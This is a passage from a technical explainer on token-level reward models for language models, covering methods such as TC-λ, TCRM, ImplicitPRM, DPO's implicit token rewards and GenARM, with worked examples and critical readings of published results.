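where $p_t$ is the sigmoid of the score at token $t$. If a correct solution of three tokens gets probabilities of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9, the loss is (0.511 + 0.357 + 0.105)/3, or 0.324.

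Under this loss, the best prediction is the share of solutions with the same opening that succeed. If that share is $q$, the average loss at that point is $-q\log p - (1-q)\log(1-p)$, which is lowest at $p = q$. Yu, Gao and Wang (2023), in *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning*, proved the same for squared error. In practice, few long openings occur twice in a training set, so the model has to give similar openings similar scores. If it memorises individual solutions instead, its early scores drift towards 0 or 1.

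In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe and colleagues trained one verifier to predict after every token whether the full solution is correct, and another to predict this only at the end. The token-level verifier improved more slowly at first, since predicting from a partial solution is harder and noisier than judging a finished one. But it ended up more accurate, and was still improving late in training when the solution-level verifier had begun to overfit. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that the extra predictions push the model to assess the reasoning throughout, whereas a solution-level verifier can memorise correct answers.

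But another result from the same experiments weakens that explanation. Dropout, which randomly switches off part of a network during training to limit overfitting, brought the solution-level verifier to about the same accuracy as the token-level one, but improved the token-level verifier only a little. Much of the benefit of copied labels may therefore come from limiting overfitting, as dropout does.

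Copying the response's label to every token also copies any mistake in that label. If the label comes from checking only the final answer, a solution that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning gets a positive label on every token. *Let's Verify Step by Step* gives some idea of how much such mistakes matter. It used a large model trained on step labels to judge whether whole solutions were sound. Smaller models trained on those judgments were noticeably better at choosing solutions than models trained on final-answer checks.

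Preference pairs have no absolute label to copy, so Rashid and colleagues copied the comparison. They applied a Bradley-Terry loss at every length $i$:

$$L_i = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c^{1:i}) - r(x, y_r^{1:i})\big).$$

The first 50 tokens of the chosen response should score higher than the first 50 of the rejected one, and likewise for other lengths. They concede that people would find such fragments hard to compare. The label records only which fragment came from the chosen response. According to their analysis, with unlimited data the difference between two partial scores gives the probability that one response, once complete, will be preferred to the other.

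Token scores can't always predict the exact probability of each verdict, because one number can't describe how widely the possible endings vary. Suppose opening A always leads to a final score of 0, C always leads to 1, and B leads to 10 or −10 with equal probability. B's response beats A's half the time and beats C's about half the time, so all three openings would need roughly equal scores to predict those results. But C's response beats A's 73% of the time, so C would also need a higher score than A.

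### Learning from later predictions

A copied label is a noisy target early in a response because it depends on all the tokens that follow. *Incremental Sequence Classification with Temporal Consistency* (Maystre, Barello and colleagues, 2025) uses later predictions to reduce this noise. The method builds on the principle that a well-calibrated prediction should equal the average of the possible predictions one token later. If the next token is equally likely to raise the predicted probability of success to 0.9 or lower it to 0.3, the current prediction should be 0.6.

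Their loss, TC-λ, is a cross-entropy at every token with the target

$$z_t = \lambda^{T-t} y + (1-\lambda)\sum_{k=1}^{T-t}\lambda^{k-1} p'_{t+k}.$$

The prime on $p'$ means that training treats the later predictions as constants. The target is the copied label when $\lambda = 1$ and the next token's prediction when $\lambda = 0$. At the last token, the target is the label for any $\lambda$. For example, if two tokens remain with predictions of 0.6 and 0.8, the label is 1, and $\lambda = 0.5$, then the target is 0.25 + 0.5 × (0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.75.

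In theory, learning from the next state's estimate can be more accurate than learning directly from outcomes because it pools data across runs. Maystre and colleagues analyse a process with several layers of $W$ states each, where each step moves at random to any state in the next layer. With enough data, learning from the next state's estimate makes the expected squared error at the first layer $W$ times smaller. Different runs pass through the same later states, so each estimate draws on runs that started elsewhere.

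Text doesn't have this structure, because two responses that differ in their third token remain different texts however they continue. If a model kept a separate estimate for each partial text, both methods would produce the same estimates. Any gain has to come from a network treating similar texts alike. Maystre and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't strictly apply to language models.

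The gain nevertheless appeared when they trained a 125-million-parameter model on four text-classification datasets. The table gives accuracy after the first four tokens and on full texts.

| Training method | OHSUMED, 4 / all | Newsgroups, 4 / all | IMDB, 4 / all | AG-News, 4 / all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label at last token only | 16.7 / 80.6 | 6.5 / 87.9 | 56.6 / 94.7 | 54.4 / 94.8 |
| Label copied to every token | 30.5 / 81.1 | 27.7 / 89.0 | 63.5 / 94.4 | 80.0 / 94.8 |
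| TC-λ | 33.7 / 81.8 | 33.4 / 88.5 | 64.7 / 94.9 | 81.4 / 95.0 |

Most of the early improvement comes from copying the label, and TC-λ adds a smaller amount. On full texts, the methods differ by about a point or less. Maystre and colleagues say both token-level methods beat last-token training there, but copied labels did slightly worse on IMDB and tied on AG-News.

They also trained a small verifier on grade-school maths solutions, using one correct and one incorrect attempt per problem. After eight tokens, the TC-λ version could distinguish correct from incorrect attempts with almost 70% accuracy. They then started twice as many solutions as they needed and used this version to drop the less promising half after ten tokens. This reached a given accuracy with 23% to 33% fewer generated tokens.

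### Temporally coherent reward modelling

Nikulkov's method, temporally coherent reward modelling (TCRM), brings the idea to preference pairs. It needs no outcome label, because the target is the model's own score at the end of the response. Write $r_k$ for the score at token $k$ and $r_K$ for the last one. TCRM adds two terms for each response:

$$L_{\text{look}} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\big(r_k - \text{sg}[r_K]\big)^2, \qquad L_{\text{smooth}} = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(r_{k-1} - \text{sg}[r_k]\big)^2.$$

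The lookahead term is the pull towards the final score described in the first section, and the smoothness term pulls each score towards the next one. The stop-gradient, $\text{sg}$, makes training treat the target as a constant. The main models minimise

$$L = L_{\text{BT}} + 0.1\, L_{\text{smooth}} + 0.01\, L_{\text{look}},$$

with both added terms summed over the chosen and the rejected response.

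The lookahead term doesn't ask an early score to match a final score that nobody could foresee. Its minimum is at the conditional expectation, the average final score over all the ways the text might continue. To see why, let $Z$ be the final score, $f$ the prediction, and $m$ the average of $Z$ given the text so far. Then

$$E\big[(Z-f)^2\big] = E\big[(Z-m)^2\big] + 2(m-f)\,E[Z-m] + (m-f)^2,$$

where each average is over the possible continuations. The middle term is zero because $Z - m$ averages to zero. The first term doesn't depend on $f$, so the error is smallest when $f = m$. If a partial response ends with a score of 2 three times in four and −2 otherwise, the best prediction is 1, with an average squared error of 3. Predicting the likelier outcome, 2, gives an error of 4.

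The smoothness term leads to the same answer. The score just before the end should equal the average final score, the score before that should equal the average of those averages, and so on back to the first token. Averaging in stages gives the same result as averaging all at once.

The lookahead and smoothness terms are the two standard ways to train a value function in reinforcement learning. The lookahead term is a Monte Carlo target, based on the eventual outcome, and the smoothness term is a temporal-difference target, based on the next estimate. The main difference is that the outcome here is the reward model's own final score, not an observed reward, so any error in that score passes to the earlier scores.

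In the smoothness term, the stop-gradient keeps each score from also moving towards the one before it, which would make its best value halfway between the previous score and the expected next score. The stop-gradient's benefit in the lookahead term is doubtful. Nikulkov says that removing it makes last-token accuracy fall faster as the weight grows, but the published tables show the opposite at six of the seven weights. At a weight of 1.0, accuracy was 72.8% with the stop-gradient and 83.8% without it. Either the claim is wrong or the table captions are swapped.

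### Accuracy halfway and at the end

Nikulkov trained each model for one epoch on 90% of Skywork-Reward-Preference, a public set of 80,000 preference pairs, and tested it on the remaining 10%. The first six backbones are Qwen3 models. Each cell shows accuracy at the last token, followed by accuracy halfway through the response.

| Backbone | Bradley-Terry only | With TC-λ | TCRM |
|---|---|---|---|
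| 0.6B | 83.9 / 48.0 | 84.0 / 52.6 | 84.2 / 63.5 |
| 1.7B | 86.5 / 52.3 | 86.5 / 54.9 | 86.5 / 57.6 |
| 4B | 90.3 / 50.4 | 89.7 / 64.5 | 89.7 / 78.1 |
| 8B | 90.3 / 52.0 | 90.0 / 62.0 | 90.4 / 74.3 |
| 14B | 93.2 / 60.1 | 92.5 / 86.3 | 93.6 / 88.7 |
| 32B | 93.5 / 60.1 | not reported | 93.6 / 88.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.6 / 51.1 | 92.3 / 71.7 | 92.5 / 84.7 |

TCRM changed last-token accuracy by at most 0.6 points in either direction. Accuracy halfway through the response rose by 5 to 34 points, depending on the backbone, and tended to be higher for larger models. The comparison with TC-λ is less informative because Nikulkov adapted that method from classification to preference pairs, with squared error in place of cross-entropy, and the table has results for only one value of $\lambda$. ImplicitPRM, which derives token scores from a DPO-style implicit reward, was more accurate than TCRM halfway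 through on the two smallest backbones, but was 6 to 11 points less accurate than the ordinary model at the last token.

The 88.9% figure also depends on the data. In a separate test, Nikulkov trained and tested TCRM on Anthropic's Helpful-Harmless pairs, where its accuracy was 66.1% halfway through the response and 72.5% at the end. On UltraFeedback, the figures were 76.1% and 81.9%. When the training and test data came from different datasets, halfway accuracy ranged from 54.5% to 71.4%. Ordinary models stayed between 48.9% and 53.8% throughout.

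### How much weight the token term can bear

The clearest measurement of the downside comes from a series of runs on Llama 3.1 8B with only the lookahead term added to the Bradley-Terry loss.

| Lookahead weight | Last-token accuracy | Halfway accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.6 | 53.4 |
| 0.003 | 92.4 | 65.6 |
| 0.01 | 92.7 | 77.9 |
| 0.03 | 92.0 | 80.3 |
| 0.1 | 88.3 | 66.8 |
| 0.3 | 88.4 | 73.5 |
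| 1.0 | 72.8 | 68.4 |
| 3.0 | 79.7 | 65.4 |

Weights up to 0.01 improve forecasts from partial responses with no measurable loss of accuracy on whole responses. A weight of 0.03 trades a little accuracy on whole responses for a little more on partial ones. Above that, both are worse, so even a developer who cares only about partial responses should keep the weight low. The irregular results at high weights look like the result of unstable training, and the ordinary recipe also varied a little between experiments, with halfway accuracies of 51.1% and 53.4%.

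Such small weights are enough because the lookahead term is summed over tokens. In the first section's example, the unweighted lookahead term was 100 and the Bradley-Terry loss was 0.313. A weight of 0.01 reduces the lookahead term to 1, about three times the Bradley-Terry loss, while a weight of 1.0 leaves it at 100, more than 300 times the loss. The model can shrink this term by giving every text nearly the same score, which makes it worse at telling good responses from bad. The stop-gradient doesn't fully prevent this, because all the scores come from the same backbone and score head.

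The smoothness term alone needed much larger weights. A weight of 0.1 raised halfway accuracy only to 61.1%, while 3.0 raised it to 82.1%, with 91.5% at the last token. Increasing the weight to 10 lowered both. The need for large weights would make sense if information about the outcome must pass back through the response one token at a time. The main TCRM model, which combines small weights on both terms, reached 84.7% halfway, more than either term alone.

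### Do whole-response scores improve?

The last-token accuracies suggest that they don't, at least on familiar data. On RewardBench 2, a harder public benchmark, TCRM scored higher than the ordinary model on five of the six backbones that have results for both. The gains were 5.8 to 8.5 points for the Qwen models with 0.6, 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, but about 1 point for the 32-billion Qwen model and for Llama. The 14-billion model lost 1.1 points, which doesn't fit Nikulkov's statement that TCRM consistently beats the baselines at larger scale.

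A related method, from *Intra-Trajectory Consistency for Reward Modeling* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025), had its main success on the first RewardBench. It starts from the same idea of averaging over continuations. If a language model would choose the next token with probability 0.95, the expected outcomes before and after that token can differ by at most 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The method copies the preference label to every token but weights each token's loss by the probability of the token that links it to its neighbour and by the probability that the neighbour's score already assigns to the correct label.

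Adding this to GRM, the reward model with a language-modelling loss from the previous section, raised the RewardBench average from 73.0 to 75.8 with a 2-billion-parameter backbone and 40,000 pairs. Without the neighbour's score in the weights, the average was 73.5, so copying preference labels seems to have contributed little. Without the next-token probability, it was 75.2. The original GRM experiment reported 69.5 for the same backbone and amount of data, so the 2.8-point gain is smaller than the 3.5-point difference between two runs of the baseline.

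Zhou and colleagues also used the scores before the last token. With a larger backbone, they took a weighted mean of the scores over the final tokens, giving each token half the weight of the one after it. Their model's average rose from 86.8 to 89.1, while GRM's rose from 86.3 to 86.8.

### Reading the scores token by token

The token-by-token changes in a forecast, which measure what each token contributed, add up to the final score:

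$$r_K = r_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{K}(r_k - r_{k-1}).$$

Nikulkov asked for the first ten Fibonacci numbers and scored the response "0,1,1,2,3,5,10,13,21,34", which has 10 where 8 should be. The ordinary model's scores fluctuated throughout. TCRM's score dropped sharply at the 10, then partly recovered as correct numbers followed. TCRM's score also fell when a response gave the right ten numbers and then added an eleventh.

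In the first case, suppose the score is 4 before the wrong number, 1 just after it and 2 at the end. The 10 then changes the score by −3, and the later numbers change it by +1 even though they don't correct the mistake. The score just after the 10 is low partly because the model might keep adding the last two numbers and write 15, 25 and 40. Once 13 appears instead, a response with only one error becomes much more likely, so the 13 gets credit.

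### A forecast is not a judgement of the text so far

A value can differ sharply from a verdict on the steps so far. A flawless first step on a very hard problem has a low value, because most attempts will fail later. For safety, Zhou and colleagues mention the opening "Sure, here is a detailed guide" in reply to a harmful request. The words are harmless in themselves, but they often come before a harmful answer, so a good forecast drops as soon as they appear.

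Forecasts can still help to locate mistakes. ProcessBench tests whether a model can find the first wrong step in a maths solution, and the benchmark score combines accuracy on flawed and flawless solutions. Nikulkov trained TCRM on maths solutions with labels only for the final answer, then flagged a step if TCRM's score fell by more than a set threshold between the end of the previous step and the end of that one. The 8-billion-parameter TCRM averaged 44.9 on the benchmark, and the best ImplicitPRM model, trained on the same data, averaged 43.2. This lead is small, given that Nikulkov chose each model's threshold on one of the benchmark's four parts.

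A 72-billion-parameter model trained with step labels scored 78.3. Size explains little of the gap, because a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family scored 73.5, although its backbone specialises in maths. Some weaker models with step labels scored below TCRM. Training data also mattered, because a TCRM model trained on general preference pairs averaged only 23.7.

Even as forecasts, the scores are imperfect. If they were true conditional expectations, the remaining error would be uncorrelated with the current score, but Nikulkov found a positive correlation. Early scores are therefore too close to the average, so when one is high, the final score tends to be higher still. Early scores also underestimated chosen responses and overestimated rejected ones, but even perfect forecasts would show that pattern when responses are sorted by outcome.

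### Who writes the rest

The expected outcome of a partial response depends on who writes the rest. In the lamp example, the value after "12 + 5 = 18" was 0.05 because the policy rarely corrected itself. If the policy caught and fixed the mistake 60% of the time, the value of the same text would be about 0.6. A model trained on a fixed dataset learns the expected outcome for whoever wrote the responses in that dataset.

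*Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) proposes scoring a partial response by its best possible completion instead of averaging over likely continuations. The score at each point should then equal the highest score available after one more token. If success scores 1, failure scores 0, and one continuation in ten succeeds, the average is 0.1 but the best is 1. The best score suits a search that can find the good continuation, while the average better predicts the result of an ordinary attempt.

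Predictions of expected outcomes can guide a search well when the model that writes the continuations also produced the training data. Yu and colleagues used copied outcome labels to train a value model for the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers to make 24. Their language model solved 11% of the puzzles when it always took the most likely next token, and 11.7% by majority vote over 100 attempts. It solved 78.7% when the value model selected which partial solutions to continue, with 20 candidates at each step.

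### One model as reward and value in PPO

PPO is a harder test because the policy changes throughout training. PPO normally trains a second model, the value model, to predict the final reward from each point in a response. Comparing this prediction with the actual reward shows whether the response turned out better than expected. A TCRM model already makes such predictions, so Nikulkov tried it as both the reward model and the value model, with Llama 3.1 8B as the policy. The penalty for drifting from the starting model was a separate loss. If it had been part of the reward, the value model would have had to predict it too.

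| Setup | Peak GPU memory (GB) | Time per step (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model, separate value model | 75.1 | 66.4 |
| TCRM for both, with a small trainable adapter for values | 54.9 | 67.7 |
| TCRM for both, frozen | 54.8 | 54.1 |

The frozen version used 27% less memory and took 19% less time per step. The time saved was almost exactly the 12.4 seconds that the ordinary setup spent updating its value model. The policy was no better than with the ordinary setup. Gemini 3 Pro compared responses from the two trained policies on 1,000 prompts, reading each pair in both orders. It picked the TCRM-trained policy's response 33.7% of the time and the ordinary policy's 34.3%. The rest were ties or depended on the order.

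That comparison used the version with the adapter, which saved memory but no time. The evidence on the frozen version's quality comes from a separate reward model, which gave comparable scores to its policy and the ordinary one. The frozen version also kept the policy closer to its starting point, with 26% less KL divergence, which may be why forecasts learned from fixed data stayed useful. A longer run that moved the policy further would be a stronger test.

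## How can token scores be fitted when only the whole response has been judged?

A developer can have the model score every token, combine the scores into one number per response, and apply the preference loss to that number. Tokens then don't need individual targets, unlike in the methods that train each score to predict the verdict. But many different sets of token scores produce the same combined number. Preference labels don't determine which of these sets the model learns, so that depends on the model's design.

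### Four ways to combine token scores

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Preference-grounded Token-level Guidance for Language Model Fine-tuning*, trained a model that gives each token a score $r_t$ between 0 and 1. They sampled $K$ responses to each prompt and ranked them from best to worst. If $s_k$ is the combined score of the response in place $k$, the model assigns the whole ranking the probability

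$$P = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_{i=k}^{K} e^{s_i}},$$

and the loss is $-\log P$. Each factor is the probability of choosing the response in place $k$ from those not yet placed. For three responses that score 2, 1 and 0 in the right order, the probability is 0.665 × 0.731 = 0.486 and the loss is 0.721. With two responses, the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry loss. In their tests, rankings of three or more responses generally worked better than pairs.

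For a response of $T$ tokens, the four ways of combining the scores are

$$s_{\text{sum}} = \sum_t r_t, \qquad s_{\text{avg}} = \frac{C}{T}\sum_t r_t,$$

$$s_{\text{max}} = C\tau \log \sum_t e^{r_t/\tau}, \qquad s_{\text{min}} = -C\tau \log \sum_t e^{-r_t/\tau}.$$

$C$ is the average length of the responses in the ranking, which keeps the average on the same scale as the sum. The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly the soft maximum favours the highest token scores and the soft minimum favours the lowest.

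The sum comes from robotics, where a robot that stays upright for longer is doing better. In text, it favours longer responses. Suppose response A has 4 tokens that score 0.8 each, and response B has 6 that score 0.6 each. B has the higher sum, 3.6 to 3.2, but A has the higher average, 0.8 to 0.6. If the labeller chose A, the loss is 0.913 with the sum and 0.313 with the average multiplied by $C = 5$. Training can correct this by lowering the scores of B's tokens. But when no score can be negative, adding a useless closing sentence never lowers the sum. It does lower the average if its tokens score below the average of the rest.

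Yang and colleagues offer the other three combinations as remedies for length bias, but the soft maximum and soft minimum are also biased by length. If all $T$ tokens have the same score $r$, the soft maximum is $C(r + \tau \log T)$ and the soft minimum is $C(r - \tau \log T)$. The table applies the four formulas to the example, with $\tau = 2$ as in the experiments.

| Combination | Response A | Response B | Preferred |
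|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 3.2 | 3.6 | B |
| Average, times $C$ | 4.0 | 3.0 | A |
| Soft maximum | 17.9 | 20.9 | B |
| Soft minimum | −9.9 | −14.9 | A |

At this temperature, doubling the length adds 2 log 2, or 1.39, to the soft maximum before scaling. Token scores span a range of only 1, so a response twice as long as another always gets the higher soft maximum and the lower soft minimum. Dividing by $T$ inside the logarithm would remove this effect. The temperature is also too high to single out the best token, because the highest-scoring token gets at most 1.65 times the gradient of the lowest-scoring token.

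Length may explain some of the results. In one experiment, Yang and colleagues trained a small summariser, using the token scores to weight the words of reference summaries. The rankings came from an automatic metric instead of human judges. The table gives ROUGE-1, a measure of word overlap with a reference summary, on two news datasets.

| Combination | CNN/DailyMail | XSum |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 40.94 | 33.62 |
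| Soft minimum | 40.78 | 33.57 |
| Sum | 40.70 | 33.27 |
| Soft maximum | 39.98 | 32.50 |
| No token weights | 38.88 | 31.79 |

The soft maximum came last of the four. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the task, since a few keywords rarely make a good summary, but its built-in preference for length could also explain the result. Their other experiment, in which a model wrote prompts for a text classifier, is consistent with the length explanation. All the prompts had five tokens, so length couldn't matter, and the combinations differed by at most 1.4 points of accuracy, about as much as repeated runs of one method.

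### Why the labels don't determine the split

With the sum, the gradient of the Bradley-Terry loss is the same for every token of the chosen response:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial r_t} = -(1 - \sigma).$$

The loss depends only on the total, so different token scores can give the same loss. Response A's four tokens total 3.2 if they score 0.8 each, if they score 1, 1, 1 and 0.2, or, without the upper limit, if they score 3.2, 0, 0 and 0. In general, $T - 1$ of the scores can take any value as long as the last one makes up the difference. The other ways of combining token scores also leave $T - 1$ of them free.

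More comparisons of whole responses don't determine how the total is divided among tokens. In the lamp example, the −1 could go to the wrong "18" or to the token after it in every response that contains the mistake. Both versions give every response the same total, because each token's score can depend on all the text so far. More generally, we can assign any number $\Phi$ to each partial response, with zero for the bare prompt and for every finished response. Adding the change in $\Phi$ at each token to that token's score leaves every total unchanged. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) shows that token rewards imply the same preferences when they differ only by this kind of change, which is known as potential-based shaping.

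Something other than the labels must therefore pick a split, and the architecture does much of this. Consider a frozen backbone with a linear score head, so that $r_t = w^{\top}h_t$. If $w$ starts at zero, the first training step on a pair makes it proportional to

$$\sum_t h_t^{c} - \sum_t h_t^{r},$$

the sum of the chosen response's vectors minus the sum of the rejected one's. A token then scores high if its vector resembles those of the chosen response more than those of the rejected one. Over many pairs, credit goes to tokens that are typical of winning responses, whether or not they influenced the labeller. Training the backbone as well allows finer distinctions, but the credit still follows from resemblance.

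A smoothness penalty favours splitting the total score evenly across tokens. Suppose four token scores must add up to 3.2, and the penalty is the sum of squared differences between neighbouring scores. The penalty is 0 if every token scores 0.8, and 10.24 if the scores are 3.2, 0, 0 and 0. Capping each score at 1 also spreads credit, because the four tokens can then reach 3.2 only if each scores at least 0.2. These restrictions can make the scores more stable, but they can also hide a single decisive word by sharing its credit among its neighbours.

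### The token scores in DPO

A response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so DPO's implicit reward is too:

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \sum_t \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

Each term can serve as a token score. With $\beta = 0.1$, a token scores 0.110 if its probability rose from 0.10 to 0.30, and −0.139 if its probability fell from 0.20 to 0.05.

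This form allows only one way to split a response's total score among its tokens. If the total for every possible response is known, up to a constant for the prompt, those totals determine the probability of every response, and therefore the probability of every next token and every token score. Credit can't be moved freely from one token to another because next-token probabilities must add up to one.

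Rafailov and colleagues worked out what this split means in terms of reinforcement learning. A Q-function gives the total future reward expected after a particular action, assuming the best possible choices from then on. Here the action is writing a token, and the total includes the penalty for drifting from the reference model. The best policy under that penalty satisfies

$$\pi^*(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) = e^{(Q_t - V_{t-1})/\beta},$$

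where $Q_t$ is the Q-function for token $t$ and $V_{t-1}$ is the value just before it. The Q-function is in turn the token's own reward $r_t$, plus $\beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$, plus the value after the token. Substituting this gives

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} = r_t + V_t - V_{t-1}.$$

If the only reward arrives at the end of the response, each earlier token's score is the change in value that the token caused. This is why Rafailov and colleagues describe a DPO-trained model as a Q-function, with its logits serving as estimates of $Q$.

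The value here isn't the ordinary average of the final reward $R$. It is

$$V_t = \beta \log E_{\text{ref}}\big[e^{R/\beta} \mid x, y_{\le t}\big],$$

where the average is over endings written by the reference model. In the lamp example, a correct answer earns 1, and the chance of reaching it falls from 90% to 5% after the error. With $\beta = 1$, the value drops by 0.85, the same as the ordinary average. With $\beta = 0.05$, it drops by only 0.14, from 0.995 to 0.850, because a small $\beta$ brings the value close to that of the best possible ending. An error then costs little if the model could still recover from it, however rarely it does.

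The theory describes the best policy for a given reward, but it doesn't guarantee that a trained model's token scores are correct. Rafailov and colleagues point out that any language model is the best policy for some reward. How closely that reward matches people's preferences depends on the training data.

Their evidence on this point is a small demonstration. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with DPO on comparisons of Reddit summaries, then took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and changed the salary from 38,000 to 250,000 dollars and the entry-level job to a management position. The token scores picked out both errors and changed little elsewhere. This is encouraging, but a few examples can't show how often the method works.

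A token can also score below zero when nothing is wrong with it. On text written by the reference model, the expected token score is $-\beta$ times the KL divergence between the reference and trained models, so it is never positive. Once training has changed the model, ordinary tokens therefore tend to score below zero.

### ImplicitPRM

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, used these scores to build a process reward model with no labels on individual steps. Their ImplicitPRM learns from whole solutions. The score of a partial solution is the sum of its token log-ratios, and the score of a step is the amount by which that sum changes. Pairs aren't necessary. With an outcome label $l$ of 1 or 0, and $r$ as the implicit reward of the whole solution, the loss can be the cross-entropy

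$$L_{\text{CE}} = -l \log \sigma(r) - (1 - l)\log\big(1 - \sigma(r)\big).$$

Yuan and colleagues prove that the score of a partial solution equals the soft value above, with the model's own implicit reward in place of $R$. They call this an exact expectation, but it is an exponential average, which lies between the ordinary average and the best outcome. The result holds for any two language models, trained or not, because averaging the likelihood ratio of finished solutions over the reference model's continuations gives the likelihood ratio of the partial solution. It therefore makes the partial scores consistent with the final scores without making either accurate.

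The experiments are therefore more informative. Yuan and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 33,000 maths problems with eight solutions each. They tried the DPO and cross-entropy losses and two others with the same implicit reward, NCA and KTO. Each trained model then scored 4, 16 or 64 solutions to each problem from MATH and picked the one whose worst step scored highest. The middle column of the table averages the results over three models that wrote the solutions. The last column shows how many problems the scoring model solved by itself.

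| Scoring model | Accuracy of chosen solutions | Accuracy when solving alone |
|---|---|---|
| ImplicitPRM, DPO | 50.4 | 25.8 |
| ImplicitPRM, NCA | 49.4 | 35.6 |
| ImplicitPRM, cross-entropy | 48.4 | 28.6 |
| ImplicitPRM, KTO | 45.7 | 46.6 |
| Llama before this training | 45.8 | 45.2 |

A single attempt was correct 39.1% of the time on average. A reward model trained on step labels from sampled continuations, following the Math-Shepherd recipe, reached 47.8% but took about 39 times as much computation as the cross-entropy version. The KTO version didn't beat that model, although Yuan and colleagues say that all four of their versions beat the baselines. Using the original Llama model's plain log-probabilities as scores gave more than half of the DPO version's gain over a single attempt. Further training on step labels didn't improve accuracy, which was 50.1%, though Yuan and colleagues caution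 that those labels were noisy.

The last column is hard to reconcile with interpreting the token scores as a Q-function. If the DPO version's token scores were accurate for every possible continuation, the model should have solved more problems than the original Llama, but it solved far fewer. DPO compares only the solutions in its training data, so a model can rank those well while moving probability to text that appears in no training pair.

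In *Extreme Region Policy Distillation*, Chen, Wang and Yan (2026) train a copy of the policy for dozens of updates on one fixed batch of maths solutions, then use the copy's log-ratios to the original as token rewards for training the original. The resulting policy did as well as the copy or better, with much less drift. Even a copy that had become worse than the original could supply useful token rewards, if the rewards were constructed differently.

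The term "implicit PRM" is now used more broadly. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) applies it to any model that infers step rewards without step labels, including some that label every step by the outcome.

### A direct test of the token scores

A reward model can choose good solutions and still credit the wrong tokens. In *MT-RewardTree*, Feng, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested for this in machine translation. They took a partial translation and the two most likely next tokens, had a language model complete the translation three times from each, and scored the results with an automatic quality metric. They labelled as better the token whose completions scored higher on average. The test set has 200 such pairs for each of six translation directions.

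A 3-billion-parameter model trained with DPO on ordinary pairs of translations preferred the better token 57.4% of the time, where chance is 50%. When the training pairs shared an opening and split at one of these tokens, accuracy rose to 66.0%. KTO gave similar results, 56.2% and 64.4%. The loss still compared whole translations in both cases, so the improvement came from choosing pairs that isolate one decision. Some of the remaining errors may be due to noisy test labels, since each label is based on only three completions per token.

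### Autoregressive reward models

Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024), in *GenARM*, dropped the reference model and used plain log-probabilities as token scores:

$$r(x, y) = \sum_t \log \pi_r(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

They call this an autoregressive reward model and train it with the Bradley-Terry loss on the two totals, each multiplied by a constant. They prove that this form can in principle represent the preferences given by any reward $r(x, y)$. Subtracting $\log \sum_z e^{r(x, z)}$ from the reward, where $z$ ranges over all possible responses, gives a log-probability. The subtracted term depends only on the prompt, so the preferences don't change.

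Summing log-probabilities tends to favor shorter responses, because log-probabilities are never positive and each extra token lowers the total or leaves it the same. For example, four tokens at −0.5 each total −2.0, which beats the −2.4 total of six tokens at −0.4 each, although the longer response has the better average. Training on preferences can offset this bias, as it can offset the bias toward longer responses when scores are never negative.

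The main purpose of these models is to guide another language model, the base model, as it writes. The next token comes from

$$\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\; \pi_r(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})^{1/\beta}.$$

Suppose the base model gives two candidate tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the reward model gives them 0.2 and 0.8. With $\beta = 1$, the products are 0.12 and 0.32, and normalizing them raises the second token's probability from 0.4 to 0.73. Generating each token takes one pass through each model. The proof above applies to whole responses, but this rule only approximates the ideal choice of token because it ignores how that choice affects the rewards available later.

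Xu and colleagues compared GenARM with ARGS, which guides generation by applying an ordinary reward model to unfinished text. GPT-4 judged responses to 300 prompts and rated GenARM's better 65% of the time and ARGS's better 26% of the time. Both methods took 7 to 8 seconds to generate 128 tokens. Transfer-Q, which extends each candidate by 20 tokens before scoring it, took 131 seconds and also lost to GenARM. GenARM won 48% of comparisons against a model trained with DPO and lost 45%. Guiding a 70-billion-parameter base model with a 7-billion-parameter reward model achieved over 70% of the improvement gained by training the large model with DPO.

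GenARM's result against ARGS is unsurprising, since ordinary training leaves scores on unfinished text almost unconstrained. For example, *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024), which reproduces the summarisation work of Stiennon and colleagues, reports scores along one summary that run from −7.04 to 0.24 before the final score of 0.65. A stronger baseline for GenARM would be a score head trained to predict the final judgement from partial responses.

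The method can also serve several goals at once. Xu and colleagues trained separate reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness and multiplied their probabilities, with weights that the user can change. The later *PARM* (2025) uses a single reward model and mixes parts of its parameters according to the user's weights. *UniARM* (2026) is also intended to cover all the objectives with one model.

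*Token-Level Inference-Time Alignment for Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to models that answer questions about images. The preference pairs were built without human labels. In each pair, the preferred answer merged the model's answers to several altered versions of an image, and the rejected answer was the model's answer to the original image. When a 1.5-billion-parameter reward model guided a 7-billion-parameter model, the larger model invented fewer details. The two models may divide text into different tokens, so the method translates the reward model's most likely tokens into the other model's vocabulary. Any token-level guidance needs this step when vocabularies differ.

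### How well implicit rewards rank whole responses

Huang and colleagues compared DPO's implicit reward with an ordinary score head on the Reddit summaries. They trained both on the same data, in the same order and at the same learning rate, using three model sizes and four random seeds. The score heads reached validation accuracies of 62.8%, 66.9% and 68.9% as the models grew from 1 to 6.9 billion parameters. The implicit rewards were less accurate at every size.

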